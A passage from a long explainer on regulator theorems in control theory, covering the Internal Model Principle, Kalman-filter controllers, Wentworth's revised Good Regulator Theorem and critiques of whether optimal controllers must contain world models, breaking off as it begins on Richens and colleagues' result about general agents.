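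Yet the timer is closer to a model in Craik's sense. Its internal state runs through the same cycle as day and night, so someone could use it in a windowless room to predict the next sunset. The light sensor only responds to the light that reaches it. A good measure would have to count both responding to the environment and reproducing its pattern without further input, and a regulator can do either without the other.

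## The Internal Model Principle in control theory

In the 1970s, control engineers proved a result called the Internal Model Principle. It concerns regulators that bring an error to exactly zero and, like the timer-driven shutter, reproduce an outside pattern in their internal state.

Let y be the difference between a room's temperature and its target. Left alone, y shrinks towards zero, but a source of heat, d, pushes it up, and a controller pushes back with an action u:

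dy/dt = −y + u + d.

Suppose that d is always 1. Without a controller, y settles at 1, where −y and d cancel. The simplest remedy is proportional control, which pushes back in proportion to the error. With u = −9y, the equation becomes dy/dt = −10y + 1, and y settles at 0.1. Replacing the 9 with 99 cuts the error to 0.01, but no number, however large, can remove it entirely, because a proportional controller does nothing when the error is zero, and the heat would then push the temperature up again.

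Integral control adds up the error over time. The controller stores a number w, which rises while the room is too warm and falls while it is too cold, and includes it in its action:

dw/dt = 9y,
u = −9y − w.

Because w keeps changing as long as there is any error, the system can settle only where y = 0. There the first equation reduces to 0 = −w + d, so the stored value w equals the disturbance d, which is 1 here, although the controller never measures d.

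The stored value reflects the disturbance and contains almost no information about the plant, which here is the room. If heat leaked out twice as fast, −y would become −2y, but that term vanishes when y is zero, so w would still settle at 1. If the cooler were twice as strong, so that the room received 2u, w would settle at 0.5, enough to cancel the same heat. The same integrator removes the error in all three rooms, and nobody could work out from w how fast a room leaks.

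Now let the heat rise and fall as sin t. The integral controller leaves an error that swings about 0.08 to either side of zero. To remove it, the controller needs a part that can produce a sine wave of the right frequency, which takes two stored numbers:

dw₁/dt = w₂ + 9y,
dw₂/dt = −w₁,
u = −9y − w₁.

When y is zero, w₁ and w₂ drive each other in a steady oscillation, like the position and speed of a pendulum. Early errors adjust the height and timing of this oscillation until w₁ equals d. The designer has to supply the frequency. If the heat varied as sin 1.1t instead, an error of about 0.02 would remain.

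Engineers treat the source of a disturbance as a separate system, called the exosystem. Its equation is dd/dt = 0 for constant heat, and for the sine wave it has two equations, those for w₁ and w₂ with y set to zero. In both cases, the successful controller contains the exosystem's equations.

### Francis and Wonham's theorem

Francis and Wonham proved in 1976 that this is necessary in linear systems, where every rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. Their result applies to exosystems whose signals do not die away by themselves. The controller must keep the whole loop stable and bring the error to zero, even after small changes in the plant's parameters. Any such controller uses feedback from the regulated variable, and its feedback path contains a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each variable it regulates. Holding both temperature and humidity steady against constant disturbances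 therefore takes two integrators.

Some algebra shows where the copy comes from. The Laplace transform turns each linear equation into a fraction of polynomials in a variable s, and the denominator shows how a component behaves when left alone. It is s for an integrator and s² + ω² for an oscillator of frequency ω. Let the output have to follow a reference signal R = N_r/D_r, and write the controller and plant as N_c/D_c and N_p/D_p. The explainer *The Internal Model Principle* derives the error as R divided by one plus the product of plant and controller, which works out as

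E = (N_r / D_r) × D_p D_c / (D_p D_c + N_p N_c).

If a factor such as s or s² + ω² from D_r stays in the denominator, the error contains a constant or an oscillation that never fades. Only D_p D_c can cancel that factor, so the loop must contain the same dynamics as the signal.

The plant itself may contain the required copy of the target's dynamics, which for a constant target is an integrator. The level y of a water tank adds up its inflow u, so dy/dt = u, and the proportional controller u = 9(r − y) brings the level exactly to any constant target r without an integrator of its own. But if the tank leaks slightly, so that dy/dt = −0.01y + u, the level settles about 0.1 per cent too low. The controller must therefore contain the copy itself if regulation is to survive changes in the plant.

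The requirement does not extend to the controller itself, as Sontag (2002) stresses in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*. If the integrator in the first example leaks, with dw/dt = 9y − 0.01w, an error of about 0.001 remains. Proportional control with u = −999y leaves the same error and stores nothing. The theorem is therefore about errors of exactly zero, and an engineer who can accept a small error does not strictly need an internal model. However, feedback alone achieves small errors only with high gain, which also amplifies sensor noise, as Wonham (2018) notes in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*.

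Sontag points out that a theorem of this kind needs an extra condition, because a system whose output is zero whatever happens to it regulates perfectly but contains no model of anything, much like the golfer's sloping ground. Francis and Wonham exclude such systems by requiring the controller to cope with changes in the plant. Sontag instead requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the disturbance. Under some further technical conditions, he proves that the system contains a part that can generate every disturbance the system adapts to. His version covers many nonlinear systems and does not require dividing the system into plant and controller.

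The principle can apply to a system with no separate controller, which makes it useful in biology. The bacterium *E. coli* steers by receptors whose activity returns to a normal level after the surrounding chemicals change. In a model that Sontag analyses, the chemical turns unbound receptors into bound ones without changing their total. The total changes only at a rate equal to y, the gap between actual and normal activity, so it is an integrator, even though the equations contain no separate controller. Sontag hoped that biologists could use the principle to choose between proposed mechanisms, since one with no integrator could not adapt perfectly to constant signals. He also describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own assumptions.

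### The abstract version and its proof

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, carried the idea over to abstract machines that need not be linear. The 2018 note restates it using only sets and functions. Let x be the joint state of the exosystem, plant and controller, next(x) the joint state one step later, and c(x) the controller's part of x. Let K be the set of joint states in which the error is zero. Wonham makes four assumptions:

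1. *Internal stability.* From any starting point, the joint state eventually enters a set A and stays there. Within A, the exosystem's state determines the states of the plant and the controller.
2. *Perfect regulation.* Every state in A is also in K.
3. *Error feedback.* While the error is zero, the controller runs on its own. If x and x′ are both in K and c(x) = c(x′), then c(next(x)) = c(next(x′)).
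4. *Detectability.* Two different states in A never produce the same endless sequence of controller states.

It follows that there is a rule M for the controller alone, with M(c(x)) = c(next(x)) for every x in K, and that c is one-to-one on A. Each state of the exosystem therefore corresponds to a different controller state, and M updates the controller state in step with the exosystem.

To prove this, let M(w) = c(next(x)) for a controller state w, where x is any element of K with c(x) = w. Error feedback guarantees that every choice of x gives the same M(w). Since A lies inside K, M also describes the controller throughout A.

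To show that c is one-to-one, suppose that x and x′ are in A and c(x) = c(x′). By error feedback, the next controller states are also equal. Both joint states remain in A, so the same argument applies at every later step. The two sequences of controller states are therefore identical, so x = x′ by detectability.

In the room with constant heat, M leaves w as it is. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, an explainer of the theorem, gives an example with a moving target. The target moves one square to the right at each step around a ring of squares. A pursuer waits until the target lands on its square, then also moves one square to the right at each step. K contains the joint states in which the two share a square. Once they meet, the pursuer's next position depends only on its present one, and M is the rule "add one", which is also the target's rule. This lets the pursuer move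 at the same time as the target. If it instead moved to where it last saw the target, it would always arrive late.

The explainer also lists weaknesses in the theorem. Everything in it is deterministic, and nontrivial examples are hard to find because error feedback and detectability are in tension. The controller's states must reveal the exosystem's state even though the controller runs on its own. This is possible because earlier errors leave a trace, as they do in the height and timing of the oscillator's wave.

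A more serious weakness is that the proof uses regulation only to place A inside K, where the controller runs on its own. If a controller ran on its own all the time, the conclusion would follow from the other assumptions whether or not the controller regulated anything. The abstract theorem therefore does not derive a model from successful regulation in the way the title of the 1970 paper suggests.

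Wonham partly answers this by deriving error feedback from robustness instead of assuming it. Suppose that changing the parameters of the exosystem and plant can give their states every possible value while the controller's present and next states stay the same. Then the controller's next state can depend only on its present one. This assumption is demanding. In the heated room, the plant's only variable, y, cannot take every value because perfect regulation holds it at zero whatever the parameters are. The linear theorem covers the room without this assumption.

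### Is it the Good Regulator Theorem for differential equations?

The Internal Model Principle and the 1970 Good Regulator Theorem rest on quite different assumptions. People often describe the principle as the theorem restricted to differential equations, but that would require every system the principle covers to meet the theorem's assumptions, and not all of them do.

| | Good Regulator Theorem | Internal Model Principle (linear) |
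|---|---|---|
| Success | lowest possible entropy of the outcome | error that goes to exactly zero |
| What the regulator senses | the system's full state | the error, and possibly more |
| Time | a single round | continuous, with lasting disturbances |
| Extra demand | no needless randomness | success despite small changes in the plant |
| Conclusion | action is a function of the system's state | controller contains the exosystem's dynamics |

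An integral controller, like a household thermostat, senses only the error, so the 1970 proof does not cover it. It can still reach zero error because its disturbance follows a fixed law. The abstract version of the Internal Model Principle does not involve differential equations.

A controller can also satisfy one theorem's conclusion but not the other's. Under proportional control with u = −9y, the action settles at −0.9d, a one-to-one function of the disturbance d, so the controller, like the steam governor, is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense. But it contains no integrator, so it has no internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense, and it leaves an error.

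A controller that measures d directly and sets u = −d also shows how the two theorems differ. It holds the error at zero, its action is a function of the state, and it is as good and as simple as the 1970 theorem requires. But it stores nothing. If the cooler is twice as strong as expected, y settles at −d, which is as bad as having no controller. The integral controller would remove the error in that room too. Francis and Wonham's theorem explains why, but the Good Regulator Theorem cannot, because its regulator is optimal for one fixed ψ.

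Both results are meant to show that a good controller must contain a model, and the principle comes closer because its conclusion is about the controller's internal state. But it doesn't prove the claim in the 1970 title either. The title refers to a model "of that system", meaning the system being regulated, whereas an integrator models the disturbances acting on that system.

### A spring and a rock

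Thobani (*Synthese*, 2024) argues that even this stronger notion of a model is too permissive. He works with the abstract version, in which a controller counts as having a model if its states follow their own rule and correspond one-to-one to the exosystem's states. His first counterexample is a bicycle's suspension.

The exosystem is the ground under the front wheel. Its state is its current height, H, and the change in height to the next step, ΔH. The plant is the frame, and regulation is perfect when the frame is level, which happens exactly when ΔH = 0. The controller is the suspension spring, whose state is its length and the change in that length. In Thobani's example, ΔH halves at each step until it is below 0.1 and then becomes zero. If the ground starts at H = 0 with ΔH = 1, it passes through heights of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 and levels off at about 1.94.

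Higher ground pushes harder on the spring, so each height gives a different length. The ground follows a fixed rule, and this one-to-one match means the spring's states do too. The ground eventually becomes level and the spring stops changing, so error feedback holds. All four assumptions are met, so the spring formally contains a model of the terrain. Yet it does not use its length to predict anything, and it carries information about the ground only because the ground is currently pressing on it.

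The example's physics is doubtful, because a real suspension spring carries the same weight at any altitude and so would return to the same length on a long level stretch. But a gauge squeezed between the ground and a rail at a fixed height would behave as Thobani needs, so the doubt about the physics is not a defense of the definition. The example also involves no real regulation, since the frame becomes level because the ground does. The abstract theorem allows this because it doesn't require the controller to cause the success.

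One reply is to tighten the definition by requiring that the exosystem not affect the controller while regulation is perfect. Thobani answers that people who cite the principle in psychology or neuroscience do not check for this separation, and would have to start doing so. He also responds with the example of a rock on a beach.

Waves arrive at regular intervals, alternating between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Nothing moves the rock after that. The rock also contains a clock, perhaps a reliable pattern of radiation, which is in a new state at every step. Its location and clock reading together determine the height of the current wave:

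| | Even clock reading | Odd clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Rock on the beach** | high | low |
| **Rock on the seabed** | low | high |

If we group the rock's states by whether they occur with a high wave or a low one, the two groups alternate in step with the waves. The groups match the wave heights one-to-one, and the sea has no influence on the rock after the first wave. The same construction works for any deterministic exosystem and any object that combines a clock with a record of how the exosystem started.

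Thobani considers whether a person could use the rock to predict waves. Because the clock never repeats, the list of states in each lump is infinite, so nobody could store it. This argument is weak for the rock, since "even" and "odd" replace the infinite list with a short rule. Anyone who could count the clock's ticks from a known starting point could forecast the waves from the table. The argument is much stronger for a complicated exosystem, where the only way to sort the clock's states might be to calculate what the exosystem does. The prediction would then come entirely from that calculation.

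### What separation from the disturbance achieves

The tightened definition excludes the spring. One test is to hold the controller's input at its zero-error value and see whether the match continues. If a failed sensor gives the oscillator in the heated room a constant reading of y = 0, w₁ still traces sin t, and the cooler still cancels the heat as long as the heat keeps oscillating in the same way. A spring lifted off the ground, by contrast, goes slack and no longer matches anything.

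The rock also passes this test, so separation is not enough to make something a model. A second test, disconnecting the stored value from the action, distinguishes the rock from the oscillator. Removing w₁ from u brings back the error in the room, which swings by about 0.1 in each direction. No such failure can occur with the rock, because it doesn't regulate anything.

Complete separation can't be required either, because a feedback controller is always ready to receive an error signal if something goes wrong. Thobani accepts this and thinks a weaker degree of independence may be enough. He thinks the missing requirement is use. A genuine model must yield predictions that represent variables in the target system, and an agent, either the controller or a person, must be able to use them to succeed at some task. On this view, whether something is a model depends partly on who is using it.

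The oscillator arguably meets this standard, since its stored value represents the heat, the controller acts on that value, and regulation fails without it. This favours the linear theorem, in which the copy is part of the feedback path and cancels the disturbance. The abstract theorem doesn't guarantee that a model is used this way, because its proof doesn't cover what the controller does to the plant. Thobani's objection therefore succeeds against the abstract theorem, which people cite for brains and robots, but has less force against the linear one.

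Even the oscillator falls well short of Craik's small-scale model. It generates one course of events and cannot try out alternatives, because it holds no information about how the room would respond to a different action. Thobani does not formally define "usable prediction", and calls for a new theorem to establish when an agent needs a model in this fuller sense.

### Beliefs that ignore the evidence

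Cognitive scientists often use "internal model" to mean a set of beliefs that a brain revises by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) works out how this notion relates to the one in control theory.

Baltieri and colleagues begin by rebuilding the abstract internal model principle. They count one system as a model of another if a homomorphism maps the second onto the first. They also point out that this mapping belongs to an outside description of the two systems and is not a mechanism inside the controller.

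They then separate the assumptions behind the classical result and find two of them troubling. One is that the controller runs on its own once regulation is perfect. Suppose a heating system has to keep a room between 19 and 21°C while people open and close doors at random. It must keep responding to the temperature even when the temperature is within that range, or it will drift out.

The other assumption is that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which consists of the environment, the plant and the controller. An ornamental pendulum swinging in the room would violate this, since the same weather would occur with many positions of the pendulum. Without this assumption, Baltieri and colleagues can still prove that the controller models the whole system. They need it only to conclude that the controller models the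 environment alone.

The Bayesian reading uses the mapping in reverse. For each controller state, an observer treats the set of environment states that map to it as the controller's belief. Suppose the environment cycles through morning, afternoon, evening and night, and the controller is in state A in the morning and evening and in state B in the afternoon and at night. When the controller is in A, its belief under this reading is that the time is either morning or evening. One step later it is in B, and the belief has become afternoon or night, which is correct because afternoon follows morning and night follows evening. As in the theorem about coupled machines, the belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities.

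This is a very limited kind of Bayesian reasoning, because observations never change the belief. A person in state A who learned that it was morning would expect afternoon next and rule out night, but the controller goes to B whatever it observes. To make the interpretation consistent, Baltieri and colleagues give the controller a coarser model of the environment, in which morning may lead to either afternoon or night because the controller does not distinguish them. Under that model, learning that it is morning does not help predict which comes next. The beliefs that go with different controller states also never overlap, unlike those of a detective who suspects the butler or the cook on Monday and the cook or the gardener on Tuesday.

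This is even odder because their framework assumes full observation. Each system can observe the complete state of any system connected to it, so the controller receives the whole state of the plant, whereas a real controller might have only a single noisy thermometer. In the Bayesian interpretation, the controller likewise observes the complete state of whatever it models, but it ignores that observation. The later theorem about coupled machines does not need full observation.

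Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control engineer's internal model is a special case of a Bayesian interpretation. Their result gives no reason to think that a controller which satisfies the principle learns from evidence as Bayesian theories of the brain suppose. The controller does learn before the error reaches zero, as each reading of y adjusts its stored values, but the principle describes it only after that learning has finished. When noise keeps disturbing the system, the learning never finishes, and engineers often build controllers for such systems around a running estimate of the system's state.

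## What an optimal controller must compute and remember

When noise keeps disturbing a plant, no controller can hold the error at zero, so engineers look for the optimal controller, the one that does best on average. Textbook methods for finding it start from equations for the plant, but the finished controller need not contain those equations, as a very simple plant shows.

Let x(t) be the plant's deviation from its target at step t and u(t) the controller's action, with

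x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t).

The number a describes what happens to a deviation if nobody intervenes, and b describes how strongly the action works. Suppose the controller sees x exactly and the only penalty is for the size of x. The best action makes the next deviation zero:

u(t) = −(a/b)·x(t).

The optimal controller depends only on the ratio a/b. A deviation left alone stays the same in a plant with a = b = 1 and doubles at every step in a plant with a = b = 2, but the optimal controller for both is u = −x. If the same random noise were added to both plants at each step, their records of deviations and actions would be identical, because under this controller the deviation is always just the latest noise.

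This problem arises in practice with adaptive controllers, which estimate a plant's parameters while controlling it. *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller* (Praly, Lin and Kumar, 1989) describes a 1985 result about one such regulator, whose estimates converge to a random multiple of the true values. For example, two parameters might both be estimated as 1.7 when their true values are 1. The control law uses only ratios of the estimates, so the regulator still converges to the optimal one even though its model of the plant is wrong.

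The two plants can need different controllers if the task changes. If x has to reach a target r at the next step, the best action is u = (r − ax)/b. That is r − x for the first plant and r/2 − x for the second, so the controllers agree only when the target is zero. Praly and colleagues describe a similar contrast. A regulator that holds the output near zero can ignore some of the noise parameters, but a controller that follows arbitrary targets must estimate them. If the target is constant, the controller can estimate fewer parameters.

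Penalizing effort also makes the best action differ between the plants. If each step costs x² + u², the best action is about −0.62x for the first plant and −0.88x for the second. *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) shows that for linear problems of this kind, apart from one pathological case, data that suffice to find the optimal regulator also suffice to identify the plant. This result concerns what a designer has to find out. The designer can discard a and b after building the controller, which stores only the multiplier of x. Other plants can share that multiplier. With a ≈ 1.45 and b = 2, for example, the best action is again about −0.62x.

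### Estimating a state the controller cannot see

Most controllers receive only noisy readings. For linear plants with Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and squared penalties, engineers have long known how to construct an optimal controller. Its core is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of the plant's state. One of the examples that Zheng, Tang and Li (2021), in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, work through is the plant

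dx/dt = −x + u + w,
y = x + v,

where y is the reading, w is noise that disturbs the plant and v is noise in the sensor. If both kinds of noise are equally strong and x² and u² carry equal penalties, the optimal controller is

dξ/dt = −ξ + u + 0.41(y − ξ),
u = −0.41ξ.

The stored number ξ is the estimate of x. The terms −ξ + u are the plant's equation applied to the estimate. The last term corrects the estimate by a fraction of the gap between the actual reading and the expected one. Larger plants have the same arrangement, with matrices in place of numbers. The designer can calculate the correction from the noise and, independently, the control law from the penalties.

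The estimate ξ is also the centre of the posterior for x. The posterior's width settles at a fixed value whatever the readings are, so ξ is the only part of the posterior the controller has to store. This controller contains much more of the plant than an integrator does. Its equations include the effect of its own actions, so an engineer could run them forward without new readings to predict how a planned series of actions would affect x.

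### Whether the estimate is necessary

The classical theorem establishes that *some* optimal controller has this form, but leaves open whether every one does. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes this point about the classical results on posteriors and control generally, which show that a designer can build optimal behaviour on a posterior but not that the behaviour requires one.

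Even in the example with one variable, the plant's equation is easy to lose. Substituting u = −0.41ξ into the first line gives

dξ/dt = −1.83ξ + 0.41y.

The number −1.83 combines the plant's own decay, the effect of the control and the correction. An engineer could build this as a leaky integrator that contains no separate description of the plant. The stored number does not have to be in the plant's units either. A controller that stores ten times the estimate and multiplies it by −0.041 to get the action behaves identically.

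Zheng and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, an optimal linear controller must be the Kalman-filter controller in different coordinates. The conditions are that it stores as many numbers as the plant has state variables and that none of its parts is redundant. A fixed, reversible linear formula then turns its stored numbers into the filter's estimates of the plant's state.

The condition about redundancy matters because the Kalman filter itself can contain a redundant part. Zheng and colleagues give an example with two state variables:

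dx₁/dt = −x₂ + u + w₁,
dx₂/dt = x₁ + w₂,
y = x₁ − x₂ + v.

The penalties are for x₁ and for effort. With the noise strengths they choose, the optimal controller is

dξ₁/dt = −3ξ₁ + y,
dξ₂/dt = 5ξ₁ − 4ξ₂ − 4y,
u = −2ξ₁.

The estimate of the second variable, ξ₂, affects neither the action nor ξ₁. In the first equation, the plant's dynamics contribute −ξ₂ and the correction contributes +ξ₂, so the two cancel. Deleting ξ₂ therefore leaves an optimal controller that stores one number for a plant with two variables. That number isn't enough to reconstruct the posterior, which covers both variables. The cancellation depends on exact values, and slightly different noise would usually undo it. But the example still refutes the claim that every optimal controller must keep the whole posterior.

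In the extreme case where every state gives an agent the same observation, its optimal policies do not depend on how the state changes, as *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) points out. This holds at least when the agent's goals concern only what it observes.

### Acting as if on the posterior

Whatever an optimal regulator stores, its actions have to suit the posterior. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth proves a version of the 1970 theorem on this basis for regulators that maximise expected utility. Let X be what the regulator sees, which may leave the state S uncertain, and let U(z) be the value of outcome z. After an observation x, the expected utility of action r is

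Σ P(s | x) · U(ψ(r, s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. The observation enters this formula only through the posterior, P(s | x). Two observations with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and an action that is best after one is best after the other.

If several actions tie for best, an optimal regulator can respond differently to two observations that lead to the same posterior. Wentworth treats this difference as needless complexity, which is also how Conant and Ashby treated needless randomness. The action of the simplest optimal regulator therefore depends only on the posterior.

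This version covers the hunter in the mist, whose aim is not a function of the bird's true direction. Suppose he sometimes hears the pheasant instead of seeing it, and a rustle on the left is as reliable as a glimpse there. Either leaves him 90 per cent sure the bird is going left, so he aims left in both cases. If the observation reveals the state completely, the posterior is a function of the state, and so is the action, as in the 1970 theorem.

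Wentworth was unsure whether the same result holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, since its best action after one observation can depend on what it does after others. Harwood showed in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the result does hold, even if chance affects the outcome after the state and the action are fixed.

Harwood's argument against choosing at random also covers pairs of observations. Suppose x and x′ lead to the same posterior, but the regulator takes r₁ after x and r₂ after x′. Over the occasions when x or x′ occurs, the outcomes have the same distribution as if the regulator had tossed a biased coin to choose between the two actions. This is either worse than always taking one of the actions or makes no difference, and in the second case the requirement of simplicity excludes it.

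For a regulator that maximises utility, the posterior and the utilities determine the best action. A regulator that minimises entropy would need more information even if it calculated every posterior perfectly, such as how often the other observations occur.

Harwood emphasises that both results concern only a regulator's behaviour. A regulator that looks up the action for each observation in a printed list satisfies them if the list is correct, even though it never calculates a probability.

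### Memory between two rounds of data

Wentworth's stronger theorem is about what a regulator stores. The data arrive in two rounds:

1. The regulator receives X, which carries information about the state S.
2. It stores a summary, M, and loses X.
3. It receives Y, which selects the task.
4. It chooses its action R using only M and Y.

The value of the outcome depends on the action, the state and the task. The task is independent of X and S, so knowing the task gives no information about the state.

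Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility and that its memory holds no more information than this requires. The tasks must also be varied enough that any two observations leading to different posteriors call for different actions in at least one task. Under these conditions the memory is equivalent to the posterior, meaning that two observations lead to the same memory exactly when they lead to the same posterior.

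To prove this, let a *strategy* be a list of the action the regulator will take for each possible task, and assume for now that every case has a single best action. Take two observations with different posteriors. The tasks are varied enough that at least one calls for different actions after the two observations, so the observations require different strategies. When it acts, the regulator can use only its memory and the task. If both observations left the same memory, the regulator would follow the same strategy after both, and that strategy would be wrong after at least one of them, so the memories must differ.

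Two observations with the same posterior require the same strategy, because the best action for any task depends on the observation only through the posterior. If the regulator kept separate memories for them, it could merge those memories without changing any action, so its memory would hold more information than necessary and violate the second demand. The two observations therefore leave the same memory, which completes the proof.

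### Three signals and two prices

A small example shows the theorem at work. A ticket will pay either 1 or nothing. A buyer first sees a signal, which is good, mixed or poor, and which gives the ticket a probability of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 of paying. Later, when the signal is no longer available, the buyer learns that the price is either 0.6 or 0.3. The expected profit from buying is the probability minus the price:

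| Signal | Probability that the ticket pays | Profit at a price of 0.6 | Profit at a price of 0.3 | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | buy at either price |
| Mixed | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 | buy only at 0.3 |
| Poor | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | never buy |

The three signals require three different strategies, so the buyer needs three memory states, one for each posterior. A fourth signal that also gave a probability of 0.5 would not need its own memory state, because the buyer should treat it exactly like the mixed signal.

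If the price is always 0.6, the buyer should decline after both the mixed and the poor signal, so two memory states are enough. Those two signals share a state, so nobody could tell from the memory whether the ticket's posterior chance was 0.5 or 0.2. If the price is always 0.3, two states are still enough, but the good and mixed signals share one.

A memory can be equivalent to the posterior without containing any probabilities. The buyer could remember the three cases by putting a red, white or blue token in a pocket. The tokens match the posteriors one-to-one, but nothing about them indicates 0.8 or 0.2, and they could equally stand for the strategies in the last column. A buyer who remembers only "buy at either price" has the memory the theorem requires without holding any belief about the ticket. When the tasks are varied enough, remembering what to believe and remembering what to do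 distinguish the same cases, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either description.

Unlike the behavioural versions, the theorem constrains the regulator's internal structure, because it assumes that everything the regulator learns in the first round passes through M. It does not show that a regulator must have such a memory. It also leaves open how the regulator gets from M and Y to an action. The regulator could again look the action up in a printed list.

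### How varied the tasks must be

For a single ticket, the prices must vary enough that between any two possible posteriors there is a price at which a buyer should accept under one and decline under the other. Ten possible posteriors therefore require nine prices. If the probability can take any value from 0 to 1, there must be a possible price between any two values, however close.

Nayebi shows that without this variety, even perfect betting does not reveal the probability an agent gives an event. In a fair bet, the agent only has to predict whether the event will happen, so it bets on the event whether it gives it a probability of 0.8 or 0.6. Nayebi constructs pairs of environments in which the best fair bet is always the same although the probabilities differ.

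A choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning reveals much more. Suppose the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An optimal agent that gives the event a probability of 0.8 will choose the bet over eight of the ten lotteries, and one that gives it 0.5 will choose the bet over five. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the fraction the agent turns down is within 1/(2K) of its probability.

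The plants that share a controller fit the same pattern. Let S be the plant the controller faces, with either a = b = 1 or a = b = 2, and suppose that the first round of data reveals it. The second round gives the plant's present deviation and a target. The controller has to remember which plant it has if the target is sometimes 10, but not if the target is always zero. The theorem can therefore apply to a plant's dynamics as well as its present state, but only if S includes the unknown dynamics and the tasks depend on them.

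A large number of tasks isn't always enough. Consider a plant that starts at zero and moves to b·u, where the first round of data gives only partial information about b. The second round announces a target, r, and the penalty is the square of the miss. Writing E for an average under the posterior, the best action is

u = r · E[b] / E[b²].

If the posterior makes b = 2 certain, this gives u = r/2. If b is 1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4, then E[b] = 1.5 and E[b²] = 3, so the best action is again r/2. The two posteriors are very different, but the best action is the same under both for every target. An optimal controller therefore needs to remember only the number E[b]/E[b²], even if it may face infinitely many targets. A different kind of task, such as a bet on whether b is above 2.5, would distinguish the posteriors, because the probability of that event is 0 under the first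 and 1/4 under the second.

The proof also assumed a single best action in every case. Wentworth writes that the conclusion holds without this assumption, but this is true only if we strengthen the variety requirement. Suppose the caretaker with three keys sees the door by daylight and must choose a key later in the dark. A different set of keys fits each door, so the set of best choices differs between any two doors. But key B opens doors 1 and 2, so he can use one memory state for both and needs only two states for the three doors. Two posteriors require separate memory states only if there is at least one task for which they share no best action.

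### Optimal action and minimal memory

The theorem requires exact optimality, and a controller that falls slightly short of it may need less memory. Suppose the three signals are equally likely, and so are the two prices. The buyer's best average profit per ticket is then 0.15 with three memory states and about 0.133 with two. A buyer who accepts about 89 per cent of the best profit can merge two posteriors, for example by treating the mixed signal as good. Later theorems replace optimality with a limit on regret. Nayebi, for instance, proves that an agent with low average regret cannot often merge histories that call for opposite and confident bets.

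Without the demand for minimal memory, the first half of the proof still holds. Different posteriors still leave different memories, and someone who knows how the signals work could recover the posterior from the memory. But the memory may also contain much more. A ship's navigator who keeps every depth sounding ever taken in a harbour has all the information in a chart and, given enough time, can choose a route equally well. Most people would call the chart a model of the harbour and the soundings raw data. The theorem excludes a memory full of raw soundings only by assuming that memory must be kept to a minimum.

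This assumption is reasonable for a small animal or a cheap sensor, which may have very little storage for what it learns, but less so for a computer with plenty of disk space. Even when storage is limited, a regulator may not reach the exact minimum, because the smallest adequate summary can be hard to find.

The argument also depends on the task being independent of the signal. If the ticket seller saw the same signal as the buyer and set a different price for each signal, the buyer could infer the signal from the price and would need no memory.

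A commenter under *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* found it remarkable that anyone could prove, given plausible conditions, that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. To apply the theorem, we might treat the training data as X, the network's learned settings as M and each new input as Y. But the theorem assumes that the network performs optimally and that M holds as little information as possible. Training does not guarantee the first, and nothing in the usual procedure forces the second. We can more easily apply the weaker claim that, to perform its tasks as well as possible, a network has to keep whatever distinctions they depend on.

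### Is it only a corollary?

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that results of this kind are close to trivial. Its author, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Ashby had worked, asked two people in engineering there about the Internal Model Principle. Neither recognised it, and one, a teacher, called it trivial after hearing it explained.

The post's mathematical objection is that regulator theorems are corollaries of the Minimal Map Theorem. By this theorem, the probability of "yes" given the data keeps everything in the data that bears on a yes-or-no question, and any other summary that does so must contain at least as much information. For example, a buyer who calculates a probability of 0.8 from some documents and then loses them should still assign 0.8.

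The objection is correct about the part of Wentworth's proof that cites the Minimal Map Theorem. The theorem shows that if the memory must keep everything in X that bears on S, and nothing more, then the memory is equivalent to the posterior. But it does not explain why a regulator would have to keep all of that information. The regulator has to keep it because its tasks vary, and the ticket example shows that the conclusion fails without varied tasks.

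*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* also objects that a regulator does not need to model the system if it can predict the utility of its options. When the agent sees the state, for example, a good policy needs only a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state, and not a description of how the agent's actions change the environment. The post concludes that theorems about internal models do not conflict with the success of model-free reinforcement learning.

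This is a strong objection to the idea that a single task requires a full model of the system. With the price fixed at 0.6, the buyer doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.5 from one of 0.2. The post's claim that modelling the utility is "minimally sufficient" is still too strong. At that price, the expected profits from buying after the three signals are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. These are three different utilities, but the buyer needs only two memory states, because the decision depends only on whether the expected profit is positive.

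The objection is weaker when the regulator learns its task late. A buyer who may face either price must be able to compare the options at both, and those comparisons together distinguish all three posteriors. If the possible tasks are varied enough, a memory that supports the right choice in all of them contains the posterior, even if its designer didn't intend it to. In a reply under the post, someone who appears to be Wentworth fully endorses the post's view of the original theorem and "at least somewhat" endorses it for the later version.

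## World models recovered from agents that can pursue many goals

A ticket buyer has to remember more if the price can vary than if it is always the same. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem based on a similar idea. If an agent acts over many steps, accepts many different goals and succeeds often enough, an outsider can work out how its environment behaves just by giving it a series of goals and noting its first action for each.

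### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has finitely many states. At each step the agent sees the current state exactly and takes one of at least two actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

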